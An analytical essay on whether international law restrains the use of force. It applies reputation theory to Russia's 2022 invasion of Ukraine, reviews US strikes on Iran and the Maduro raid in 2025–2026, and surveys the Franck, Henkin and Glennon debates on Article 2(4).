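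A newer approach, just securitization theory, borrows its structure from the old debate about just wars and tries to say when treating an issue as an emergency is morally permissible. One condition, according to *Symposium introduction*, is an objective threat that is likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of what the speaker wants to protect. Iraq would have failed this test, since even a hidden stock of chemical shells could not have threatened the survival of the United States or Britain. A nuclear bomb would have been more serious, but ElBaradei's inspectors, who were best placed to rule it out, left Iraq on 18 March because the invasion was about to begin.

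## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022: reputation as a restraint

The United States and Britain faced few penalties from other states for invading Iraq. No government imposed sanctions on them, and France and Germany, which had opposed the war, remained their allies. Russia faced far heavier penalties for invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western leaders had warned for months that it would. Reputation theorists think law restrains states mainly because they expect such penalties if they break it. Russia's leaders seem to have expected lighter penalties than they faced, but they may also have thought Ukraine was worth them.

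### What a breach costs a selfish state

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, gave the fullest version of the theory in a 2002 article and a 2008 book, *How International Law Works*. He uses almost nothing that Franck, Koh and the Chayeses rely on. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) assumes that states are rational and care only about their own interests. Under these assumptions, states have no preference for obeying the law, do not care whether a rule is legitimate, and do not keep a promise merely because they made it. Guzman wants to show that law can matter even to such states.

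Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, sums up the theory as three ways a breach hurts the violator: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means the other parties stop keeping their own promises. Retaliation means they punish the violator, for example with trade sanctions. Reputation means other governments trust the violator's promises less, so they offer less in exchange for them in later negotiations.

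Guzman thinks reciprocity and retaliation often fail. Reciprocity works only if the victim has something to withhold, and Ukraine could hardly have deterred Russia by threatening to invade it back. Retaliation hurts the state that retaliates, so each government would rather leave it to others. Reputation largely avoids this problem, because a government loses nothing by thinking worse of a state that has broken its word.

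A government changes its opinion of another state only when it learns something new about it. If Iceland and Lesotho promised not to invade each other, neither would earn any trust by keeping the promise, because neither was ever going to invade. A breach that everyone expected is just as uninformative. Guzman's example is a country in civil war that breaks an environmental treaty because its inspectors cannot travel safely.

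In his model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to sacrifice more to keep its word than a state with a bad one. Suppose they expect the trusted state to accept a sacrifice of up to 10 and the distrusted state up to 4. If keeping a promise requires a sacrifice of 2, observers expect both states to keep it and learn nothing when they do. If it requires 7, they expect only the trusted state to keep it, so the trusted state loses trust by breaking the promise and the distrusted state gains trust by keeping it. If it requires 50, they expect any state to break the promise, and no state's reputation suffers for doing so.

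Reputation therefore works best when the temptation to cheat is moderate. Guzman calls it "a thumb on the scale", which can change only close decisions. In a passage from his 2002 article, quoted in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011), he wrote that the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements "are unlikely to be affected by international law". Thompson remarks that this leaves Guzman surprisingly close to sceptics such as Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whom Guzman had set out to answer.

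### A rule for deciding on a strike

A simple rule can show when reputation would tip a decision to attack. A selfish government strikes if

$$q \times e \times S - C > \frac{p \times L}{1 - d}$$

The left side is what the government gains by striking. $S$ is the loss it fears if it does nothing, $q$ is the probability of that loss, and $e$ is the share of the danger that a strike would avert. $C$ is what the government loses directly by striking, including through casualties and the enemy's response.

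The right side is what the government loses in reputation by striking. $p$ is the chance that other states blame the government, and $L$ is what it then loses each year because they trust it less. $d$ is the weight it gives to each year compared with the year before ($\delta$ in the treaty game of Downs and his colleagues). A loss of $L$ this year, $dL$ next year, $d^2L$ the year after and so on adds up to $L/(1-d)$.

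Suppose $q$ is 0.3, $e$ is 0.5, $S$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 50. The gain from striking is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 50, or 100. If blame is certain ($p$ = 1) and $d$ is 0.9, the total reputational loss is ten times the yearly loss, $L$. The government therefore strikes if $L$ is 8, because the total loss is 80, but holds back if $L$ is 12, because the total is 120. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $L$ for a real state.

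| Case | Gain from striking | Reputational cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ = 8 | 100 | 80 | Strike |
| $L$ = 12 | 100 | 120 | Hold back |
| $L$ = 12, with $q$ at 0.35 | 125 | 120 | Strike |
| $L$ = 12, with $p$ at 0.5 | 100 | 60 | Strike |
| $L$ = 12, but the leader counts only two years | 100 | 22.8 | Strike |

The restraint in the second row is fragile. Raising the probability of disaster from 0.3 to 0.35 reverses the decision, and few intelligence agencies could distinguish between those two probabilities. Halving the chance of blame, as a government might do by striking in secret, also reverses it.

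The rule probably overstates how much reputation restrains states, because it treats $L$ as fixed. In Guzman's model, if other states can see how much a government stands to gain from striking, they will expect it to strike and will think no worse of it when it does. $L$ should therefore shrink as $S$ grows.

### Whose reputation, and for what

The last row of the table reflects a criticism that Rachel Brewster, then at Harvard Law School, made in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009). She points out that the reputation Guzman describes belongs to the state, but the government that decides to break the law may soon be gone. A government with two years left in office may care only about the losses in those years and leave the rest to its successors. At an $L$ of 12, the losses it cares about are 12 + 10.8, or 22.8, instead of 120.

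A new government may also find the damage easy to repair. Brewster's example is the George W. Bush administration's detention of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators said breached the Geneva Conventions. If foreigners blamed Bush's policy, the next president could restore trust fairly quickly. If they blamed American voters, restoring trust would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that lets presidents do much as they like in wartime, hardly anything would help. In that last case the bad reputation belongs to the state, but no president has much reason to protect the state's reputation, because no president can do much to change it.

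Dictators can have short time horizons too. One who fears a coup may think only of the next few months, though one who feels secure may look far ahead. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036, which should have given him more reason than most presidents to worry about later losses. A short time horizon is therefore not an obvious explanation for the invasion, although outsiders cannot know how secure he felt.

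Another objection is that a bad reputation in one area may not spread to others. George Downs, one of the managerial model's critics, and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations. It might keep its trade treaties but neglect its environmental ones. Guzman accepts this but says reputation still matters, since the state has a good name in trade to protect. In his 2008 book he compared the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out.

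Brewster doubts that breaking one agreement does even limited damage to a state's reputation for keeping others. If a country elects a Green government, other states may expect it to keep environmental treaties more strictly but to break trade agreements that limit environmental rules. What they infer from a breach depends on the reason for it. A government that invades its neighbour to take land is not obviously less likely to repay a loan or deliver oil, and buyers of Russian oil evidently still expected Russia to deliver.

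### What Russia could expect after Crimea

Russia had already broken its promises to Ukraine once. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. In February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea. Putin denied for weeks that they were Russian, which kept the rule's $p$ low. He annexed the peninsula on 18 March.

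The other members of the G8, a club of large industrial economies, suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. But Russia kept much of its relationship with the West. In 2015 European companies agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines to carry Russian gas to Germany. Russia hosted the football World Cup in 2018. In 2019 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, restored the voting rights it had taken from Russia over Crimea. Russia had faced even milder consequences for its 2008 war with Georgia, because the new American administration announced a "reset" of relations within months.

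Russian officials had learned from past experience to expect foreign opposition to fade. On 21 February 2022 Putin held a televised meeting of his security council about recognising two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, who had been president during the Georgian war, predicted that tensions would eventually subside and that foreign governments would tire of the quarrel and ask Russia to resume talks. The meeting was partly staged, so it is weaker evidence than private minutes would be. Still, Medvedev was estimating $L$, and his estimate was reasonable given what had happened before.

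Guzman's theory suggests another reason for a low estimate. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, probably few governments trusted its promises about Ukraine, so it had little of that trust left to lose by invading in 2022.

The full-scale invasion nevertheless surprised many governments. American and British intelligence had predicted it, but the head of the French armed forces said afterwards that French analysts had doubted Russia would invade because conquering Ukraine would bring it monstrous losses. The analysts already knew that Russia was willing to break the law, but they had misjudged how much it would sacrifice to control Ukraine.

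Russia's leaders were surprised too. They apparently expected to take Kyiv within days, so they badly underestimated $C$. The United States and its allies also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The freeze was retaliation, in Guzman's terms, and it was much larger than the sanctions of 2014. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said a month later that nobody could have predicted it.

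The rule describes a strike to avert a feared loss, and Russia's prize is harder to fit into it. Putin said NATO's advance into Ukraine was a matter of life and death for Russia, and if he believed it, $S$ was enormous. But in 2021 he had published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If he mainly wanted to rule Ukraine, he was pursuing a gain, and no reassurance about NATO would have satisfied him.

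Putin also offered a legal justification for the invasion, which shows that he knew the rule. In his speech on the morning of the invasion, he cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, claiming to defend the separatist regions at their request, and complained that Western countries had themselves ignored international law in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya. But Russia had recognised the regions as states only three days earlier, and American officials had spent weeks publishing intelligence about pretexts they expected Russia to invent. Few governments accepted the justification, and Russia was almost certain to be blamed.

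### Condemnation and punishment

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on 25 February, so the question went to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but they record what governments were willing to say.

| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2014 | Rejected any change to Crimea's status | 100 | 11 | 58 |
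| 2 March 2022 | Deplored the invasion and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejected Russia's annexation of four more regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for Russia to pay reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| 24 February 2025 | Called again for Russia to withdraw | 93 | 18 | 65 |

In 2022 most governments evidently thought the ban on force still applied, though the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran may have weakened it since. But when the UN General Assembly moved from stating the rule to imposing a penalty on Russia, almost fifty of those governments withheld their support. In 2025 the United States itself voted against a resolution that called on Russia to leave Ukraine.

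Only about a third of the 141 governments that deplored the invasion imposed sanctions on Russia. Kenya did not, although its ambassador gave a widely admired speech against Russia at the Security Council, arguing that African states had accepted the borders their colonisers drew because the alternative was endless war.

Thompson's model of what he calls the sanctioners' dilemma helps explain the gap. All the states that benefit from a rule want somebody to punish a violator, but whoever does so bears the burden. A powerful state also has to consider whether others will see its sanctions as law enforcement or as bullying. It will act if the breach hurts it more than the sanctions will, counting both material losses and the political harm from any opposition. Other states weigh the trouble of supporting it against the trouble of offending it. The potential violator tries to predict all this,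 and complies if it expects a punishment worse than complying.

The March vote probably made sanctions easier for the United States and the European Union, because it showed that most of the world did not regard Russia as the victim. But it could not reduce the sanctions' material cost. The European Union had been buying about 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia, and in 2022 it sanctioned Russian coal and oil but did not ban Russian gas. Before the invasion, Putin could reasonably have thought that Europe would not risk losing the gas it needed for heating.

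Thompson is more hopeful about enforcement than Guzman, partly because a state may punish one breach for fear that others will follow. Singapore, for example, rarely imposes sanctions without a Security Council decision, but it did so in March 2022. Its ministers explained that a small country depends on the principle that large ones may not invade their neighbours. Many other small countries depend on the same principle but imposed no sanctions, presumably because Russian grain, fertiliser or weapons mattered more to them.

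### A breach as a warning

Andrew Blandford, an American lawyer, thinks Guzman counts the wrong losses. In Guzman's account, a state that breaks a rule gets worse terms in later treaties, or no treaties at all. That loss seems trivial compared with a war, though it might worry a country that depends on trade. Blandford argues that when a state breaks a rule about security, others conclude that it is dangerous as well as unreliable, and they protect themselves. Rivals form alliances against it and buy more weapons. Other states refuse it informal help, such as bases, permission to fly over their territory, and votes at the UN.

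He calls such a breach a "focal point", a game theory term for something that lets people coordinate because each expects the others to notice it too. Governments can never be sure of one another's intentions, and many will disagree about whether a given military build-up is threatening. A broken rule is a common signal that draws attention to the underlying act, suggests that the offending state no longer accepts limits it once agreed to, and makes it easier for others to respond together. For example, Blandford thinks that Soviet breaches of the wartime agreements with the Allies helped bind the Western alliance together at the start of the Cold War.

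The losses he describes are losses of security, which is also what a government hopes to gain by attacking. If a strike meant to remove one threat creates a hostile alliance, $L$ may be large even when $S$ is large.

Finland and Sweden's decisions to join NATO look like strong evidence that the invasion damaged Russia's reputation. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO admit no new members. Finland had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, and Sweden had avoided military alliances for two centuries. In January 2022 fewer than a third of Finns wanted to join, but by May, three months after the invasion, about three quarters did. Both governments applied that month. Finland became a member in April 2023, which roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia, and Sweden followed in March 2024.

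Russia also suffered the other harms on Blandford's list. Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces three days after the invasion. In 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and related needs by 2035, though pressure from President Trump contributed a good deal to that decision. Russian airlines lost the right to fly over most of Europe.

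It is much less clear that the invasion's illegality caused these reactions. Finns could see a neighbour's army shelling cities, which would have been frightening even if the Charter had allowed it. Blandford acknowledges that force is alarming in itself, and claims only that breaking the law makes it more so. To test this, one would compare attacks that were equally illegal but not equally threatening, or equally threatening but not equally illegal.

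Crimea and Iraq allow rough comparisons of this kind. Russia's seizure of Crimea was plainly illegal, yet in 2014 Finland and Sweden cooperated more closely with NATO without applying to join. A year after the invasion of Iraq, which most international lawyers also thought illegal, seven countries joined the US-led alliance, most of them because they feared Russia. States seem to balance against a neighbour that might attack them next, and they cannot identify that neighbour from the law alone.

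Blandford could reply that Iraq was a weaker signal because the United States and Britain could at least base a legal argument on old Security Council resolutions. He could also point to Turkey's refusal to admit American troops in 2003, since he expects violators to lose that kind of informal help. And he concedes that when states have stopped taking an institution seriously, others learn less about who is dangerous from violations of its rules. In Ukraine's case, his argument best explains the timing and coordination of the response. Dozens of governments announced sanctions in the same week, and the unmistakable breach of a rule they all shared must have made it easier for them to agree.

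It is also uncertain how much NATO's enlargement hurt Putin. He said in 2022 that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no immediate threat, as long as the alliance did not move forces there. According to Finnish officials, Russia then sent most of the troops stationed near Finland to fight in Ukraine. A government that expected NATO to attack would hardly have left that border so thinly defended. Either the war took priority, or the Kremlin had never feared the alliance as much as it claimed, in which case the prospect of new members would not have deterred it.

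### The states that carried on

Much of the world kept trading with Russia, and some countries traded with it more. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's oil imports in 2021 and more than a third, at a discount, by 2023. China's trade with Russia rose from about $147 billion to $240 billion over the same period. Turkey condemned the invasion and sold drones to Ukraine, but it refused to join the sanctions and increased its exports to Russia. The United States did not penalise India for its purchases until August 2025, when Trump added a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods.

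This supports Downs and Jones. A refinery in Gujarat needed to know whether Russia would deliver its oil, and the invasion of Ukraine was poor evidence about that. In Europe, where Russia's state gas company cut deliveries in 2022, Russia's reputation as a supplier collapsed along with its reputation as a neighbour. The damage to its reputation as a supplier came from broken supply commitments as well as the invasion, so it was only partly a penalty for breaking the ban on force.

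The clearest loss of the kind Guzman describes appeared in the first peace talks, where Russia could no longer get much in return for a promise, even when it might have wanted to make one. In March 2022 Ukrainian negotiators offered to give up joining NATO, but they would not rely on another Russian promise to respect Ukraine's borders. They wanted the United States, Britain and others to guarantee Ukraine's security, which those governments were reluctant to do.

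The invasion fits Guzman's theory. He had written that high stakes would outweigh reputation, and they apparently did. But the theory may fit too easily, because if Putin had held back, Guzman could have said that $L$ was large enough. Brewster makes this objection to the theory in general, arguing that unless reputational harm can be measured beforehand, it becomes an "error term" that makes the theory invariably correct. Medvedev's forecast is at least independent evidence, from before the invasion, that a senior Russian official thought the harm would pass.

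Reputation may have mattered more later in the war, when Russia had fewer friends and needed them more. In the autumn of 2022, with Russian forces retreating, American officials worried that Putin would use a nuclear weapon. Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons that November, and the CIA's director, William Burns, said in December that the concerns of Xi and of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect in Moscow. China and India had kept trading with Russia and could still withhold that trade, while European countries had already cut most of theirs. But the United States had also threatened catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear strike might have achieved little on a long front, so Putin would have had strong reasons to refrain even if China and India had said nothing.

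## Venezuela and Iran, 2025 to 2026: is the ban on force a dead letter?

The United States led the effort to punish Russia for invading Ukraine. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites, seized Venezuela's president and went to war with Iran. Most international lawyers who have written about these attacks think they broke Article 2(4), but many governments declined to say so. Some writers now call the ban a dead letter, as others have since 1970. People debating this often treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence: whether the ban is still law, whether it makes wars rarer, and whether it stops great powers.

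### Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran was close to building nuclear weapons. That day, several Security Council members called the attack a clear violation of the Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

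On 27 June the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) reported the strikes to the Security Council under Article 51, the Charter's exception for self-defence. It claimed collective self-defence, which means helping an ally that is under attack, and cited more than forty years of Iranian attacks, including hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024. But it said the strikes were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, because it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would not use a nuclear weapon. The United States relied on past attacks to meet Article 51's requirement of an "armed attack" for strikes whose purpose was preventive.

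Israel's earlier strikes on reactors could not show whether the ban had weakened, because in 2007 Israel stayed silent and Syria hid the damage. In 2025 Israel and the United States acknowledged their strikes, and Iran complained. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. After the American raid, Britain's representative told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a serious threat and that Britain had not taken part. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) points out that Britain carefully avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire, but the fighting stopped before a vote.

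In 1981 Britain voted to condemn the Osirak raid and applied Webster's test of necessity to it. Its evasion in 2025 suggests that the ban's influence had weakened, at least when the attacker was the United States and the target was Iran.

### The seizure of Maduro, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, fought a gun battle at President Nicolás Maduro's compound, and took him and his wife to the United States. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people died.

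Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Council two days later that the raid was a law-enforcement operation to arrest an indicted drug trafficker who was not a legitimate head of state. UN News (2026) reports that he also cited the arrest of Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, during the 1989 American invasion, and called drug trafficking a threat to American security. The security claim hints at self-defence, but Waltz mainly argued that the raid was an arrest and so fell outside the ban. South Africa's representative replied that no state may enforce its own law inside another without that state's consent.

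Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects the statements from that meeting. Colombia, Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Russia and China condemned the raid. France said it ran counter to the principle of non-use of force, and Denmark called it a dangerous precedent. Britain reaffirmed its commitment to the Charter but did not apply it to the raid, and Argentina praised Trump's "decision and determination".

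A month later, nobody had proposed a resolution in the Security Council or the General Assembly. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) contrasts this with what followed earlier invasions by permanent members.

| Invasion or raid | Draft resolution against it in the Security Council | General Assembly vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grenada, 1983 | Vetoed by the United States | 108 for, 9 against, 27 abstaining |
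| Panama, 1989 | Vetoed by the United States, Britain and France | 75 for, 20 against, 40 abstaining |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Vetoed by Russia | 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
| Venezuela, 2026 | None by 1 February | None by 1 February |

The silence is poor evidence of what governments thought the law was. European governments needed American support for Ukraine, Colombia was trying to repair its relations with Trump, and Venezuela's new leaders had to deal with Washington. But small countries also had reasons to fear the United States in 1983, and 108 governments still voted against it.

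Waltz had told the Council that there was "no war against Venezuela". On 3 December Trump wrote, "We won the war in Venezuela in one day", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

### The war on Iran, from February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, while American and Iranian negotiators were still holding talks. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on American bases and civilian targets in the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

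The American justification kept changing. Trump said Iran had been about to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, but he soon backed away from this. In an Article 51 letter to the Council, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Waltz claimed both self-defence and the collective defence of Israel, and called the campaign "the latest stage" of a conflict already under way. According to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), Israel also invoked Article 51.

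Reed Rubinstein, who holds Chayes's and Koh's old post as the State Department's Legal Adviser, gave the fullest defence in an April statement, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reprints. He argued that Iran and its allied militias had attacked American forces well over a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, and that Iran had fired directly on Israel twice in 2024. He concluded that an armed conflict already existed when the United States joined it in June 2025. He considered the ceasefire that month only a pause, because all sides kept preparing to fight. In his view, a state already in a lawful conflict need not show that another attack is imminent before each new operation.

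Rubinstein said outright that the United States was not relying on imminence. But he added in a footnote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack comes before a hostile state has the weapon, which is the traditional argument for preventive war.

A rebuttal in Just Security called the ongoing conflict a "red herring", because the United States had still not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it or on Israel. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors who are more sympathetic to Israel, had regarded its June 2025 attack as part of a continuing defence against Iran and its proxies. But in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they find the 2026 attack harder to justify, because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Chatham House's *President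 Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) adds that Israel had planned the operation with the United States for months, which suggests a war of choice.

The UN Security Council met on the first day of the war. Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the strikes, but most of the fifteen members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel, as PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports. According to Chatham House, only Russia, China and Colombia focused their statements on the evident breach of the ban on force.

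The Council passed Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran for its "egregious" attacks on neighbouring Gulf states. The resolution was easy to defend in law because many of those states had not joined the war. But the Council did not condemn the countries that had attacked Iran first, because the United States could veto any resolution against itself.

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that began on 8 April, but the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) describes how both sides launched new strikes within days of a June agreement to end the war. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). Two days later the blockade was still in force and had turned away 163 commercial ships. A blockade is a use of force,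 and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression explicitly lists it.

### Franck's death certificate and Henkin's reply

In 1970, before he developed his theory of legitimacy, Thomas Franck published *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* in the *American Journal of International Law*. He counted about a hundred outbreaks of fighting between states since 1945 and concluded that only the words of the ban on force remained.

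Franck thought the ban's drafters had prepared for another Hitler, who would openly send tanks across a border. By 1970 states more often fought by arming rebels in each other's countries, and outsiders could rarely tell who had attacked whom. Nuclear weapons had made it seem suicidal to wait to be attacked. The superpowers had also claimed special rights in their own regions. The United States used the Organization of American States to justify its intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, and the Soviet Union made a similar argument for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Behind these problems, Franck saw a wide gap between what the rule demanded and what governments thought their interests required.

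Louis Henkin replied in the same journal the next year that "the death certificate is premature" and that Franck "judges the vitality of the law by looking only at its failures". A law against murder may be working well in a city that has murders, and judging it requires some idea of how many there would be without it. Henkin thought governments had stopped assuming that their neighbours might attack at any time, and that the Charter was partly responsible. He also noted that no government had been willing to declare Article 2(4) dead.

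Both men were partly right, because Franck was mostly describing what the superpowers did and Henkin was describing what the great majority of states no longer did. Henkin's point about failures shows only that a list of breaches cannot prove the rule useless. He could not count the wars that the rule had prevented.

### Glennon's argument from desuetude

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, turned Franck's complaint into a claim about legal validity after NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's approval. He argued that states are bound only by rules they consent to, and that they can withdraw consent through their conduct as well as through what they sign. In his view, a treaty that many states break seriously and for a long time falls into desuetude and becomes a "paper rule". In a 2003 article in *Foreign Affairs* he cited a count of 291 interstate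 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, involving 126 of the UN's 189 members. He concluded that the Charter's rules on force had collapsed, and that governments should decide whether to fight by asking whether a war was wise, because no law governed the decision.

Most international lawyers reject the claim that the ban on force is a dead letter, partly on technical grounds. The 1969 convention on treaties does not list desuetude, or lapse through disuse, among the ways a treaty can end. Lawyers who accept the idea usually treat it as a form of tacit agreement, which requires the parties generally to have given up on the rule. The votes on Ukraine suggest that they have not. Many lawyers also class the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that only another rule of the same rank can replace it.

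The figure of 291 is also less damaging than it sounds, because it includes many small interventions. The Correlates of War project, an academic database that counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, lists about forty interstate wars after 1945.

Glennon's better point is that his critics give great weight to what governments say, even though governments have good reason to praise a rule they intend to break. If a ban on force could remain law after any number of attacks, as long as the attackers sent the UN a justification, calling it law would tell us very little about how states behave.

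### The test of 1986

The International Court of Justice had faced the same difficulty in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had armed rebels there and mined the country's harbours. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the Charter directly, so it had to decide whether customary law, which comes from what states do and believe they must do, also banned force. Both sides agreed that it did, but the judges wanted to confirm this from the practice of other states, many of which had used force since 1945.

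The Court held that a custom does not require perfect obedience. States need only generally follow the rule and treat departures from it as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a state appears to break a rule but defends its conduct by claiming an exception, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador and other countries against Nicaragua, so it had confirmed the ban on force while breaking it. The Court added a qualification that matters more today, which is that the custom itself may change if a state claims a new right or exception and other states accept it in principle.

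| American action | Main justification | Claim of a Charter exception | Response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Collective self-defence of Israel | Yes | Most Western allies avoided the legal question |
| Seizure of Maduro, January 2026 | Arrest of a fugitive | Not as the main argument | Many called it a breach, but nobody proposed a resolution |
| War on Iran, February 2026 | Self-defence in an ongoing conflict | Yes | Some called it a breach, some supported it, and many avoided the question |

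Both attacks on Iran easily pass the Court's test. On the first day of the war, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* described the United States as no longer interested in even claiming to respect international law. But a government that thought the ban was dead would not have needed the letter Waltz sent ten days later, or the several pages of legal argument Rubinstein published the following month.

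The Venezuelan raid fits the test less well. Waltz described it as outside the ban altogether, and did not seriously argue that it fell within an exception. He still conceded that there is a rule against attacking states, but his reasoning would let any country remove a foreign president if it could indict him and had an air force. Few governments showed any sign of accepting that reasoning as a general principle.

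Rubinstein's argument is probably the greater danger to the rule, because it looks more respectable. If a conflict lasts until both sides stop preparing to fight, bitter enemies will almost always be in one, and the ban would protect only states that already get along. By the same reasoning, Iran could have cited the June 2025 strikes to justify bombing American bases in January 2026, without having to show that an American attack was imminent.

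The Court's test therefore depends on how other governments respond. Marc Weller, an international lawyer writing for Chatham House, worries that they said too little, because a breach becomes a precedent if nobody calls it a breach. He expects Western governments to find it harder to oppose Russian or Chinese attacks without inviting charges of hypocrisy.

Several Western ministers publicly played down the law rather than staying silent. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the attack under international law would have little effect and that this was no time to lecture allies. The Dutch foreign minister said international law was not the only framework for judging it. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security.

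Shany and Cohen see two possible ideas behind such remarks. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, as many people said of Kosovo. The other is that no law can oblige a state to wait for its own destruction, which would revive the right of self-preservation that states claimed before 1945. When the Belgian minister excused a breach, he still recognised the rule. A general right of self-preservation would do more damage, because it would let each government decide when the rule applied to it.

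Writers who think the ban is resilient can point to the governments that spoke out. Spain and Italy denied that the war was legal, France criticised it, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, first supported the attack and then called it inconsistent with international law. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks the law is alive but that lawyers read it too narrowly. He accepts that the United States was in a continuing conflict with Iran, yet he calls the Maduro raid "a singular example of State aggression". He was partly answering the legal scholars Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, who had argued in reply to Shany and Cohen that states' frustrations do not show general dissatisfaction with the Charter's rules.

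The ban is still law, which answers the first of the three questions. No government has renounced it, the United States still usually justifies its actions under the ban's terms, and enough states call breaches illegal. What "self-defence" covers is less certain than it was in 2024. If more governments come to accept that an old quarrel plus a dangerous weapons programme amounts to an armed attack, the article could lose most of its content without any change to its wording.

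### Whether wars have become rarer

The best evidence that the ban changed the world concerns conquest. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, two Yale law professors, argued in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the decisive change came before the Charter, when states renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Until then war had been a lawful way to collect a debt or settle a grievance. *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* quotes their claim that the outbreak of war "was the order" rather than a breakdown of the international order.

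Hathaway and Shapiro describe the rules that applied before states outlawed war as a connected system. A state that won territory in war owned it, and a treaty signed under threat of force was valid. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not impose sanctions on an aggressor. Once states outlawed war, they had to reverse each of these rules. Conquest no longer gave a state ownership of territory, coerced treaties became void, and other countries could punish an aggressor by cutting it off from trade and other benefits, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting.

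By their count, from 1816 to 1928 states made about 1.2 conquests a year and took an average of some 295,000 square kilometres a year, about eleven times the area of Crimea. After 1948 states made about one conquest every four years and took some 15,000 square kilometres a year. The chance that an average state would lose territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent, or from about once in 75 years to once in nearly 600.

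Conquest hardly slowed in the first twenty years after the pact, when Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union took enormous amounts of territory. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the victors of 1945 gave most of it back. That is true of Manchuria and Ethiopia, but the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states until 1991. In 2020 the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries had nearly disappeared, but that states still tried fairly often to seize small pieces of territory, especially where few soldiers guarded them.

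The record for war in general is much less clear. The Correlates of War database lists 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. On average, about 0.4 began each year up to 1945 and about 0.6 a year afterwards, so such wars became more frequent. But the number of states rose from 23 to more than 190 over that time, and the number of pairs that could in principle fight each other rose from about 250 to about 18,000, so the risk for any one pair fell steeply. Measuring risk per pair makes the modern period look more peaceful than it was, because most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Burundi, are hardly able to fight each other.

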